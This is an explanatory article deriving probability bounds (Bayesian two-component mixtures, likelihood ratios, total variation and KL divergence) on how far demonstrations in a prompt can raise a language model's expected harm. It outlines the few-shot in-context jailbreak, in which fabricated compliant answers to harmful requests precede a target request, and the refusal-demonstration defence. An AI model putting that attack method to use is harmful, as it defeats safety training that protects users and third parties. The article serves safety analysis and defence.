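# Can examples in a prompt raise a language model's risk of harmful output only so far? Likelihood-ratio and total-variation bounds

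## What does it mean to limit the influence of examples in a prompt?

A large language model takes a starting text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, so we can treat the model as a probability distribution over all possible texts. An answer is one draw from the distribution of continuations of the prompt. Changing the prompt changes this distribution but not the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training.

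A common way to change a model's answers is to put examples in the prompt. Each example, called a demonstration or shot, is a request and a response for the model to follow. The model adapts to its prompt without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the continuation of "Marie Curie was", though the prompt contains no instruction to name nationalities.

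Examples in a prompt can also lead a model to behave harmfully. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe such an attack in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. The attacker collects a few harmful requests, writes a compliant answer to each, and puts the request they want answered at the end. The demonstrations need not be on the same subject as that last request. The researchers also tried the reverse as a defence, in which the developer places harmful requests with refusals before the user's input.

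If a developer could prove that five harmful demonstrations raise the risk of a harmful answer only slightly, they would have a reason to allow five and block fifty. Bounds that could support such a proof use two standard tools from probability theory. Likelihood ratios measure how much more probable a text is under one hypothesis about its origin than under another, and total variation distance measures how much two probability distributions differ.

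### Expected harm

Any such proof needs a number to limit. Wei and colleagues give every possible answer a harm score between 0 and 1. The expected harm R of a prompt is the average of that score over the answers the model would give, each weighted by its probability:

R(p) = sum over all answers a of P(a | p) × score(a)

Here p is the prompt and P(a | p) is the probability of answer a given that prompt. If a model refuses 95 times in 100, each refusal scores 0, and the other five answers score 0.8 each, the expected harm is 0.04. When the only possible scores are 0 and 1, expected harm is the probability of a harmful answer. Experiments usually report a similar measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

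Expected harm is defined for a single prompt, so a limit for one prompt may not hold for another. It is also an average, so a 1% chance of the worst possible answer counts as much as the certainty of an answer that scores 0.01. Someone also has to supply the scores. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) use a scale from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. They assume each sentence has a true score but acknowledge that real scoring is more ambiguous.

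### The two-component mixture

The next thing a proof needs is a rule for how the answers depend on the prompt. In a real model that dependence runs through billions of parameters, and nobody can write it down in a form that would support a theorem. Wei and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues put a much simpler, hypothetical object in its place. They take the model to be a weighted sum of two distributions of text, a harmful component P_H and a safe component P_S:

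P(text) = λ P_H(text) + (1 − λ) P_S(text)

The prior weight λ (α in Wolf and colleagues' notation) is the harmful component's share before the prompt includes any demonstrations. It is like the probability that a biased coin comes up "harmful". A single toss, before the first word, decides which of two writers produces the entire document. A reader cannot see the coin but can guess from the text so far which writer is at work, and has to make that guess to predict the next sentence well.

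As Wolf and colleagues point out, the mixture must run over whole sequences, not single answers. If a new coin toss picked the writer of each answer, the earlier part of the document would carry no information about which writer comes next, so the two components would keep the weights λ and 1 − λ whatever the prompt contained.

Wolf and colleagues argue that any language model can be written as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one. Training text comes from many sources, each with its own distribution, so one can sort the sources into two groups and add up each group. This is correct, but any distribution is also a mixture of two identical copies of itself, and then no prompt favours either copy. We therefore can't predict anything from the decomposition without further claims about how the two components differ. Those claims are hard to check directly, because there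 is no natural way to separate the components of a real model. In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which they had trained further to behave badly, as a stand-in for the harmful component.

### How a prompt shifts the weights

The effect of a prompt now follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of an answer given a prompt is the probability of the two together divided by the probability of the prompt. With the mixture in both places, this reads

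P(a | p) = [λ P_H(p, a) + (1 − λ) P_S(p, a)] / [λ P_H(p) + (1 − λ) P_S(p)]

Under the harmful component, the probability of prompt and answer together is P_H(p) × P_H(a | p), and the same holds for the safe one. Substituting both gives

P(a | p) = w P_H(a | p) + (1 − w) P_S(a | p)

w = λ P_H(p) / [λ P_H(p) + (1 − λ) P_S(p)]

The prompted model is again a mixture of a harmful and a safe component, and only the weight has moved from λ to w, the posterior weight. Wolf and colleagues give the same formula in an appendix. It becomes easier to use as odds. Dividing w by 1 − w cancels the common denominator and leaves

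w / (1 − w) = λ / (1 − λ) × P_H(p) / P_S(p)

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule, in which the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of the prompt. Almost any long text is very improbable under both components, but because only the ratio matters, the text does not change the weights if it is equally improbable under both.

Suppose a model has λ = 1%, so the odds of the harmful component to the safe one are 1 to 99. Each harmful demonstration is 20 times as likely under the harmful component as under the safe one, and the final request is equally likely under both. Whatever the demonstrations, answers from the harmful component have an expected harm of 0.9 and answers from the safe one 0.02. The model's expected harm is then w × 0.9 + (1 − w) × 0.02.

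| Harmful demonstrations | Odds, harmful to safe | Posterior weight w | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1.0% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 20 : 99 | 16.8% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 400 : 99 | 80.2% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 8,000 : 99 | 98.8% | 0.89 |

The three demonstrations raise w by about 16, 63 and 19 percentage points, but each raises the log-odds by the same amount. That amount is the natural logarithm of the demonstration's likelihood ratio, which we call its evidence. Here it is ln 20, or about 3.0. The log-odds start at −4.6 and cross zero between the first and second demonstrations, which is where w passes 50%. A plot of w against the number of demonstrations is an S-shaped curve.

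A refusal that is 20 times more likely under the safe component has evidence of −3.0, so it exactly cancels one harmful demonstration. The defence that Wei and colleagues tried follows the same logic. Making the model safer at the start by reducing λ a hundredfold, to 0.01%, only delays the point at which w passes 50% from the second demonstration to the fourth.

The example also makes two assumptions about the components that do not follow from Bayes' rule, so a theorem has to state them. One is that the second demonstration has a likelihood ratio of 20, like the first. Its ratio is conditional on the first demonstration and could be different; a near-copy of the first might add almost no evidence. The other is that the safe component keeps giving safe answers after a page of harmful examples.

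### Where the picture comes from

The idea that a model infers something hidden from its prompt was around before people applied it to safety. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a 2023 survey, credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning. They asked why a model trained only to predict text should follow examples, when ordinary documents rarely look like lists of questions and answers. They proposed that models learn to do this because documents are coherent. A page of short biographies, for example, tends to move from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such pages well, a model must infer from the first sentences what kind of page it is reading. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a concept. In their account, the model's prediction is an average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by that concept's probability given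 the prompt. The two-component mixture is the same average with only two concepts.

Their main theorem assumes that each concept is a hidden Markov model, a simple process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step, and that the language model fits its training distribution exactly. As examples accumulate, the average log-likelihood ratio per example, for a wrong concept against the right one, stays below zero. The likelihood ratio therefore shrinks towards zero, and the model's prediction becomes the best possible one. This requires the concepts to differ enough within each example to outweigh how unusual it is for a prompt to string unrelated examples together. The theorem applies in the limit of infinitely many examples.

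To see whether trained networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues generated an artificial data set of about ten million tokens from five concepts and trained small networks on it. Accuracy rose with the length of the examples and with their number, which went up to 64. When the training data held only one concept, more examples brought no improvement. When the prompt came from a concept outside the training mixture, in-context learning failed, as the formula suggests it should, because reweighting can only raise the weight of concepts that already have some. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, which fits the formula less well because a product of fixed likelihood ratios does not depend on order.

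Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, replaced the infinite limit with a finite number of examples. They also went beyond hidden Markov models to any mixture of tasks that meets a few conditions: every token has a minimum probability, every task has a minimum prior weight, successive examples are nearly independent, and the tasks are far enough apart in KL divergence (the average log-likelihood ratio over texts from the right task). Under these conditions, with high probability, the likelihood ratio of a wrong task to the right one falls exponentially in the number of examples. Because this holds even with scrambled labels in the examples, they conclude that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it".

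The safety arguments draw quite directly on this work. Its three authors also worked on the paper by Wolf and colleagues, whose main proof uses the same framework, and Wei and colleagues cite it for their mixture. The approach is still in use. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the latent-concept model to safe demonstrations. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same sum of log prior odds and log-likelihood ratio to model how examples lead a language model to adopt a persona. Whether real models update by Bayes' rule is a separate empirical question, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that they generally violate it.

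### Enough to move the model, or too few to move it

The theorems of Xie and colleagues and of Wies and colleagues explain why examples work, so they address how many examples are enough. A safety limit needs an upper bound on how much influence a given number of examples can have. The odds formula can give either result, depending on what one assumes about the evidence in a demonstration.

Suppose that every harmful demonstration is *at least* 20 times more likely under the harmful component. This sets an evidence floor, Δ = ln 20. Each demonstration then raises the log-odds by at least 3.0, and enough of them will push w past any level below 100%. But the ratio could also be 10,000, in which case a single demonstration would raise w from 1% to 99%. An evidence floor therefore cannot establish a safe number of demonstrations.

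Now suppose that every demonstration is *at most* 20 times more likely under the harmful component. This limit is an evidence ceiling, written B. One demonstration can then raise w to at most 16.8%, and two can raise it to at most 80.2%. The demonstrations might also have no effect, since a ratio of 1 also satisfies the assumption.

So the claim that enough demonstrations will move the model rests on a floor, the claim that few enough cannot move it rests on a ceiling, and neither claim follows from the other. Wei and colleagues assume a floor and prove that a certain number of demonstrations is sufficient. Wolf and colleagues also prove that prompts of a certain length suffice. Because this length grows for better-aligned models, they suggest that "limited prompt lengths may serve as guardrails in theory". Their appendix shows that this does not follow from the theorem alone, because the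 lengths are upper bounds on what an attacker needs and shorter prompts might work.

A cap on w limits only the share of the harmful component. To cap expected harm, we also need to know how much the average harm score can change when the distribution of answers changes by a given amount.

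## How does closeness between two output distributions limit the difference in harm?

We can bound the difference in harm without using the two components. For a single request, we compare two distributions over the model's possible answers. N(a) is the probability of answer a when the prompt contains only the request (N for no demonstrations), and D(a) is its probability when demonstrations come first. R_N and R_D are the expected harms under N and D. If we know R_N and have some measure of how far D is from N, we can bound R_D. These bounds hold for any two distributions, so they apply to every language model, but we still have to find out how close D and N are.

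### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between D and N is half the summed absolute difference between them:

TV(D, N) = ½ × sum over all answers a of |D(a) − N(a)|

The total variation distance is 0 if the demonstrations change nothing and 1 if D and N have no possible answer in common. Both distributions add up to 1, so whatever probability some answers gain, others lose. The sum therefore counts every shift twice, and the ½ corrects for this. *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) also gives an equivalent definition, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and N assign to any one set of answers. The set of all answers that became more likely has this largest difference.

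Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a request:

| Answer | Harm score | N | D | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 0 | 95% | 90% | −5 points |
| Vague answer | 0.3 | 4% | 6% | +2 points |
| Detailed answer | 1 | 1% | 4% | +3 points |

The absolute changes add up to 10 points, so the total variation distance is 0.05. Expected harm rises from 0.022 to 0.058, which is an increase of 0.036. The increase can never exceed the distance. To see why, write it as

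R_D − R_N = sum over all answers a of [D(a) − N(a)] × score(a)

The answers that became more likely gained TV(D, N) in total. Each gain is multiplied by a score of at most 1, so together they add at most TV(D, N) to expected harm. The answers that became less likely can't add anything, because no score is below 0. Swapping D and N gives the same limit on a decrease, so

|R_D − R_N| ≤ TV(D, N)

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) prove this inequality for language models' answers in *ThinkSafe*. To make reasoning models safer, they train each model on its own filtered answers, and they use the inequality to bound how much the filtering can change scores on harmless requests. No tighter bound is possible without more information about the scores, because the two sides are equal when every answer that gains probability scores 1 and every answer that loses probability scores 0.

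Scores that run from l to u can be put on a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting l and dividing by u − l. Applying the inequality and scaling back gives a limit of (u − l) × TV(D, N). On the scale from −1 to +1 that Wolf and colleagues use, a distance of 0.05 allows a change of up to 0.10. Without a highest and a lowest score there is no limit, because even a tiny shift in probability could go to an answer with an enormous score. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) therefore assumes that its training loss, which has no natural maximum, stays between −M and M, and notes that clipping can enforce this.

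Total variation counts every change in the answers, including harmless ones. If all the demonstrations are in French, the model will probably answer in French. The distance will then be close to 1, and the bound will allow almost any amount of harm, even if the model refuses as reliably as before. Comparing the distributions of the scores instead would avoid this, but when the only scores are 0 and 1, the distance between those distributions equals the size of the change in expected harm, so we would already need to know the change we are trying to bound.

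### Limits on the ratio

Suppose instead that the demonstrations make no harmful answer more than M times likelier, so that D(a) ≤ M × N(a) for every answer with a score above 0. Multiplying both sides by the score and adding up over all answers gives

R_D ≤ M × R_N

Harmless answers have a score of 0 and add nothing to either sum, so the bound doesn't depend on how much more likely a refusal becomes. It also holds when the scores have no maximum. In the three-answer example, the ratios for the two harmful answers are 1.5 and 4, so M is 4 and expected harm is at most 0.088.

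The log-ratio, ln(D(a) / N(a)), is often easier to work with because log-ratios add when ratios multiply. It compares the probability of one answer under two prompts, while the evidence of a demonstration compares the probability of one text under two components, so a cap on either quantity does not cap the other.

Research on data privacy uses the same inequality. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record makes no set of outputs more than e^ε times as likely. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) shows that if a person assigns a non-negative value to each possible consequence, contributing their data changes the expected value by a factor of at most e^ε. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) gives a version of the bound for training language models, rather than prompting them. If a set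 of correct answers has probability Q before training, its probability afterward is at most e^(1/β) × Q, where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model.

The two kinds of limit differ most when harm is rare. The table compares a total variation distance of 0.05 with a log-ratio cap of 0.5 (M = 1.65).

| Expected harm without demonstrations | Most allowed by TV = 0.05 | Most allowed by a log-ratio cap of 0.5 |
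| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 5.01% | 0.0165% |
| 1% | 6% | 1.65% |
| 30% | 35% | 49% |
| 70% | 75% | no limit (over 100%) |

If the base rate of harmful output is 0.01%, the total variation bound allows demonstrations to make harm up to 501 times as frequent. A million harmful requests would produce an expected 100 harmful answers without demonstrations. With demonstrations, the expected number is at most 165 under the log-ratio cap and 50,100 under the total variation bound. The log-ratio cap is tighter whenever the base rate is below about 7.7%.

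A ratio limit prevents a rare harm from becoming common even when the answers change a lot in other ways. If no answer becomes more than M times likelier, total variation can still be as large as 1 − 1/M, which is 0.39 for a log-ratio limit of 0.5.

But a ratio limit is also easier to break. If one harmful answer goes from a probability of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, its ratio is a million, though it adds at most a millionth to expected harm. Differential privacy has a weaker condition that tolerates such cases. For every set S of answers it requires only

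D(S) ≤ e^ε × N(S) + δ

For scores between 0 and 1, it follows that R_D ≤ e^ε × R_N + δ. To extend the guarantee from sets of outputs to scores, we can treat a score of 0.3 as a 30% chance that a judge calls the answer harmful. Expected harm is then the probability of that verdict, and Dwork and Roth prove that further random processing of an output can't weaken the guarantee. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01%, if R_N is 0.01%, R_D can be at most 0.0265%. Setting δ to 0 gives the ratio bound, and setting ε to 0 gives the total variation bound.

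### Limits from KL divergence

A direct calculation of total variation would have to go through every possible answer, and there are far too many. KL divergence is easier to estimate. KL(D‖N) is the average of ln(D(a) / N(a)) over answers drawn from D, so we can sample some answers with the demonstrations in place and look up their probabilities under both prompts. Two inequalities then turn the result into a limit on total variation. The first is Pinsker's inequality:

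TV(D, N) ≤ √(KL(D‖N) / 2)

Lee and colleagues prove the inequality by sorting the answers into two groups, those that are more likely under D than under N and the rest. Merging the answers within each group leaves total variation unchanged and can only reduce KL divergence, so it is enough to prove the inequality for two outcomes. If D gives the first group probability x and N gives it y, the KL divergence has its minimum of zero at x = y, and its second derivative in x is 1 / (x(1 − x)), which is at least 4. Integrating twice shows that the divergence is at least 2(x − y)², and x − y is the total variation distance.

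The second is the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality:

TV(D, N) ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL(D‖N)))

One proof Canonne gives starts from the overlap between the distributions. Summing the smaller of D(a) and N(a) over all answers gives 1 − TV, and summing the larger gives 1 + TV. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these sums is at least the square of the sum of √(D(a) × N(a)), which is at least e^(−KL) by Jensen's inequality. So 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−KL), which rearranges to the result.

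At KL = 0.02, Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to 0.10 and Bretagnolle–Huber limits it to 0.14. At KL = 2, Pinsker's bound reaches 1 and is vacuous from there on, because total variation never exceeds 1. Bretagnolle–Huber gives 0.93 at that point, which would be too loose a limit on the increase in harm to reassure most developers, but it stays below 1 for every finite KL divergence. Canonne shows that it is never more than √2 times Pinsker's bound.

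Both inequalities also ignore how rare the harm was to begin with, which loses a lot of information. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, describe a way to keep it. For scores between 0 and 1, treat R_D and R_N as the chances of heads for two biased coins. The KL divergence between the coins is then at most the divergence between the full distributions:

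R_D ln(R_D / R_N) + (1 − R_D) ln((1 − R_D) / (1 − R_N)) ≤ KL(D‖N)

There is no simple formula for the largest R_D that satisfies this, but a computer can find it easily. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that Pinsker's bound is a relaxation of the coin form, so the coin form is always at least as tight. With a base of 0.01% and KL = 0.02, the coin form allows an expected harm of about 0.63%, whereas Pinsker's bound allows 10.01%. At KL = 2, the coin form allows about 28%, while Pinsker's bound excludes nothing.

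The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also matters. If the 0.02 were KL(N‖D), which averages over answers given without demonstrations, the probability of harmful output could rise from the same base of 0.01% to about 2%, because that average gives little weight to answers that are rare under N, including the harmful ones.

### How limits on single tokens add up

Developers can often control single tokens more easily than whole answers, since software picks the tokens one at a time. Suppose that at every step, whatever the answer so far, the demonstrations raise the log-probability of any token by at most 0.01. Each token's probability then grows by a factor of at most about 1.01. But the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratios add up. Over 500 tokens they can reach 5, which would make an answer e⁵, or about 148, times as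 likely. An expected harm of 0.01% could rise to 1.48%, and from a base of 1% the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the harm. Dwork and Roth give the same rule for running several private algorithms on the same data, where the values of ε add up.

Total variation accumulates as well. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) includes a short proof that starts from one distribution over texts and replaces its rule for choosing tokens with the other distribution's rule, one position at a time. If the two rules are within ε of each other at every position, each replacement moves the distribution over whole texts by at most ε, so n replacements move it by at most nε. With ε = 0.01, this limit reaches 1 at 100 tokens. For the limit to guarantee a total variation of at most 0.05 over a 500-token answer, ε would have to be at most 0.0001.

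The factor of 148 assumes the worst case, where every token of a harmful answer gets the full boost. The bound is tighter if the cap applies in both directions, so that no token becomes more than 1% more or less likely. The probabilities at each step must still add up to 1, so increases and decreases nearly cancel, and the *average* log-ratio per token is at most about 0.01² / 2, or 0.00005. KL divergence adds up over the steps of an answer, so it is at most 0.025 for 500 tokens. By the coin inequality, a base risk of 0.01% can then rise to about 0.75%, roughly half of what the factor of 148 allows. Dwork and Roth's sharper composition theorem uses the same cancellation.

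### What follows from coherent probabilities alone

So far we have assumed some measure of closeness, but one bound requires only that the model's probabilities are coherent, meaning that the probabilities of prompts and answers obey the definition of conditional probability. Language models that multiply token probabilities meet this condition automatically.

Let the prompt be n tokens long. Imagine that the model writes a text from scratch, with no prompt at all, and let "harm" be the event that a harmful answer begins right after token n. Then

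P(harm | prompt) = P(prompt and harm) / P(prompt) ≤ P(harm) / P(prompt)

The inequality holds because texts that start with this prompt and continue with a harmful answer are only some of the texts that have a harmful answer in that position.

This is a ratio bound with M = 1 / P(prompt). Conditioning on an event of probability α multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α, so the bound is strong when the event is common. Lee and colleagues apply this to a safety filter, where the event is that the filter accepts the answer. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, the filter rejected 0.74% of the answers to harmless requests. Over that whole set of requests and answers, keeping only the accepted ones therefore multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 1.0075.

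Any particular prompt is a rare event. For a long text that a model generates itself, −ln P(text) is close to the length times the average entropy per token, where entropy measures the model's uncertainty about what comes next. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) attributes this result to Bell and colleagues. Suppose the average is 1, which means a typical token probability of about 37%. Five demonstrations of 100 tokens each then have a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. If P(harm) is 0.01%, the upper bound on the probability of harm is about 10²¹³.

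Ten tokens are enough to make the limit useless. With the same numbers, they have a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the limit is already 2.2. An attacker's prompt may also be unlike anything the model would write, which could make its probability even lower. Setting a minimum probability for every token would not solve the problem. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* shows that with a minimum of η, some texts of T tokens can still have a probability of only η^T.

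A cleverer proof would not help either, because a model with coherent probabilities can still reach the worst case. Any model can be changed so that it always gives a harmful answer after exactly one prompt, which can be any chosen 500-token text, and its probabilities will remain coherent. If that prompt has a probability of 10⁻²¹⁷, the change raises the overall probability of harm by at most 10⁻²¹⁷, which no test on randomly drawn texts would detect.

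To get a useful limit, we have to either assume something about how the model responds to its prompt or constrain that response. Some decoding methods (rules for picking the next token) do the latter by capping the ratio directly. The mixture assumption alone is not enough, since Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt will push the likelihood ratio between two sufficiently distinguishable components arbitrarily far. Wei and colleagues' lemma adds assumptions about the demonstrations.

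## How do Wei and colleagues bound the effect of harmful and safe demonstrations?

Wei and colleagues prove that enough harmful demonstrations in the prompt bring the model's expected harm within any chosen distance ε of that of the harmful component. They also prove that enough safe demonstrations, which pair harmful requests with refusals, bring it within ε of that of the safe component. Their theorem gives a sufficient number of demonstrations in each case.

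A lemma first bounds the gap in expected harm using only the mixture and the likelihood ratio of the whole prompt. The proof then adds three assumptions, under which that ratio shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations.

### The assumptions

The prompt is p = (x₁, y₁, …, x_k, y_k, x), where each x_i is a request, y_i is the response shown for it, and x is the target request that the model has to answer. The model is the mixture λ P_H + (1 − λ) P_S of a harmful component P_H and a safe component P_S. After the prompt p, the expected harm is R_P(p) for the model, R_H(p) for the harmful component and R_S(p) for the safe component.

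The first assumption beyond the mixture is that requests are equally likely under both components:

P_H(x) = P_S(x)

One then cannot tell from the wording of a request which component will generate the answer. One could defend the equality on the grounds that the user writes the requests, not the model. The proof requires the equality to hold for every request in the prompt, including those that follow earlier demonstrations.

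Next, earlier demonstrations do not affect how either component answers a request:

P_H(y | x₁, y₁, …, x) = P_H(y | x), and the same for P_S

The model as a whole can still learn from its demonstrations under this assumption. Wies and colleagues, who make a weaker version of the assumption, point out that independence within each component does not carry over to the mixture. In the example of the two writers, each answers every request in their own fixed way, but the earlier answers still show which of them is writing.

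Finally, every demonstration has an evidence floor Δ. For a harmful demonstration,

P_H(y_i | x_i) ≥ e^Δ × P_S(y_i | x_i)

and for a safe demonstration the components swap places. If Δ = 2, each harmful response is at least 7.4 times as likely under the harmful component, and each refusal is at least 7.4 times as likely under the safe one.

### Lemma A.1

The lemma in Wei and colleagues' appendix limits how far the model's expected harm can be from that of one component. Wolf and colleagues had already proved a slightly tighter form, and their argument shows where each factor comes from. For the harmful component, the difference in expected harm is

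R_P(p) − R_H(p) = sum over all answers a of [P(a | p) − P_H(a | p)] × score(a)

By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values of its terms. No score is above 1, so

|R_P(p) − R_H(p)| ≤ sum over all answers a of |P(a | p) − P_H(a | p)|

To bound the terms on the right, go back to the formula for the prompted mixture:

P(a | p) = [λ P_H(p, a) + (1 − λ) P_S(p, a)] / [λ P_H(p) + (1 − λ) P_S(p)]

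Removing the safe term from the denominator can only make the fraction larger, and removing it from the numerator can only make it smaller. If c stands for (1 − λ)/λ × P_S(p)/P_H(p), these two steps give

P(a | p) ≤ P_H(a | p) + c × P_S(a | p)

P(a | p) ≥ P_H(a | p) / (1 + c) ≥ (1 − c) × P_H(a | p)

So the model's probability for an answer exceeds the harmful component's by at most c × P_S(a | p) and falls short of it by at most c × P_H(a | p). In either case the difference is at most c times the sum of P_S(a | p) and P_H(a | p). Each of these distributions adds up to 1 over all answers, so the total is at most 2c:

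|R_P(p) − R_H(p)| ≤ 2 × (1 − λ)/λ × P_S(p)/P_H(p)

Wolf and colleagues prove the limit in this form. Since 1 − λ is below 1, replacing it with 1 gives a simpler, larger limit of (2/λ) × P_S(p)/P_H(p). The two limits are nearly equal when λ is small.

The same argument works for the safe component with the roles swapped, giving a limit of 2 × λ/(1 − λ) × P_H(p)/P_S(p). Wei and colleagues' simplification replaces the λ in the numerator with 1, so for a well-aligned model their limit is about 2 × P_H(p)/P_S(p). If λ is 0.001, that is a thousand times larger than it needs to be.

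### From the lemma to Theorem 4.5

The lemma holds for any prompt, but it is useful only if we know the likelihood ratio. We can write the probability of the whole prompt, under either component, as a product that has one factor for each request and one for each response, given all the text before it. The ratio P_S(p)/P_H(p) is therefore a product of ratios. Those for the requests equal 1, because requests are equally likely under both components. In those for the responses, the earlier demonstrations drop out, because they do not affect either component's answers. For harmful demonstrations this leaves

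P_S(p)/P_H(p) = product over i of P_S(y_i | x_i)/P_H(y_i | x_i) ≤ e^(−kΔ)

By the evidence floor, each of the k ratios is at most e^(−Δ), so the lemma bounds the gap by (2/λ) × e^(−kΔ). Under the independence assumption, R_H(p) equals R_H(x), so the model's expected harm approaches the harmful component's expected harm for the bare request.

The gap is at most ε once (2/λ) × e^(−kΔ) ≤ ε. Taking logarithms gives the number of harmful demonstrations that is enough:

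k ≥ [ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε) + ln 2] / Δ

For safe demonstrations the 1/λ is missing, and the number is

k ≥ [ln(1/ε) + ln 2] / Δ

If λ = 0.001, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.01, the first formula gives 12.2 / 2 = 6.1, so the theorem requires 7 harmful demonstrations. The second gives 5.3 / 2 = 2.65, so the theorem requires 3 safe ones.

Because of the logarithms, safety training that cuts λ tenfold adds only ln(10)/2, or about 1.2, to the number of harmful demonstrations needed in this example. Requiring a gap ten times smaller adds the same amount to both numbers. Doubling the evidence in each demonstration halves both.

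The theorem concerns the model's distance from a component, so its implications for harm depend on that component. If the harmful component would answer a difficult request poorly, with an expected harm of 0.3, then more harmful demonstrations bring the model's expected harm close to 0.3 and no further. The theorem does not imply that six harmful demonstrations are too few.

### An exact identity

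A shorter derivation, which Wei and colleagues do not give, replaces the lemma's inequality with an equation. Since the prompted model is a mixture with posterior weight w, its expected harm is the same weighted average of the components' expected harms:

R_P(p) = w R_H(p) + (1 − w) R_S(p)

Subtracting R_S(p) from both sides, or both sides from R_H(p), gives the two gaps exactly:

R_P(p) − R_S(p) = w × [R_H(p) − R_S(p)]

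R_H(p) − R_P(p) = (1 − w) × [R_H(p) − R_S(p)]

The model's risk therefore differs from the safe component's by the posterior weight times the difference in risk between the components. This follows from the mixture alone, as long as we calculate w, R_H and R_S for the full prompt. It doesn't require an evidence floor or any assumption about how likely the requests are or whether the demonstrations affect either component's answers.

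Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, give a version of this identity for models that accept images as well as text. In their version, the probability of a harmful answer is p_s + (p_h − p_s) × the posterior weight, where p_h and p_s are the probabilities of a harmful answer under the two components. Their proof unnecessarily assumes that p_h and p_s are the same for every target request and every set of demonstrations, and that the posterior weight depends only on the demonstrations, not on the target request.

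To compare the identity with the lemma, keep λ = 0.001 and Δ = 2, and suppose that each demonstration has evidence of exactly 2. Let the expected harm be 1 for the harmful component and 0 for the safe one, so that the gaps are as large as possible. The table gives the distance from the component that the demonstrations imitate.

| Demonstrations | Harmful: lemma's limit | Harmful: exact gap | Safe: lemma's limit | Safe: exact gap |
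| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.999 | 2.0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 271 | 0.993 | 0.27 | 0.00014 |
| 2 | 37 | 0.948 | 0.037 | 0.00002 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 0.712 | 0.0050 | 0.000002 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.251 | 0.0007 | below 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.091 | 0.043 | 0.0001 | below 0.000001 |
| 6 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.00001 | below 0.000001 |
| 7 | 0.0017 | 0.0008 | 0.000002 | below 0.000001 |

For harmful demonstrations, the lemma's limit is uninformative up to the third demonstration, because a gap in expected harm cannot exceed 1 anyway. After that, the limit approaches twice the exact gap. Under the lemma, meeting the target of 0.01 takes seven demonstrations, because the limit at six is 0.012, although the exact gap at six is already 0.006.

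The factor of 2 accounts for most of that remaining difference. Wolf and colleagues use a scale from −1 to +1, on which the expected scores of two components can differ by 2, so their bound needs the factor. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected scores can differ by at most 1, and the factor is unnecessary. The triangle inequality introduces it by counting every shift of probability twice.

For safe demonstrations the difference is much larger. A model with λ = 0.001 is within 0.001 of its safe component before it reads any demonstrations, so it needs none to be within 0.01. The theorem still requires three, the same number a model would need if the odds between its components started out even, because the lemma does not use λ and so does not account for how safe the model was to begin with.

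Solving the identity for k shows the part that the prior weight plays. In this worst case, the numbers of demonstrations needed are

harmful: k ≥ [ln((1 − ε)/ε) + ln((1 − λ)/λ)] / Δ

safe: k ≥ [ln((1 − ε)/ε) − ln((1 − λ)/λ)] / Δ

The same term that makes harmful demonstrations less effective also reduces the number of safe ones needed. With the numbers above, the formulas give 5.75 for harmful demonstrations and −1.2 for safe ones, so 6 harmful demonstrations and 0 safe ones are enough. If we tighten ε to 0.0001, safe demonstrations are needed, and the identity gives 2 while the theorem gives 5.

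### When a request carries evidence

The theorem, unlike the identity, needs a single split of the model into components for which all the other assumptions hold at once.

The claim that requests are equally likely under both components is hard to defend when an attacker writes the request. If the target request is more likely under the harmful component, it raises w even without any example answers. Wolf and colleagues treat an adversarial prompt as one that is much more probable under the harmful component than under the safe one.

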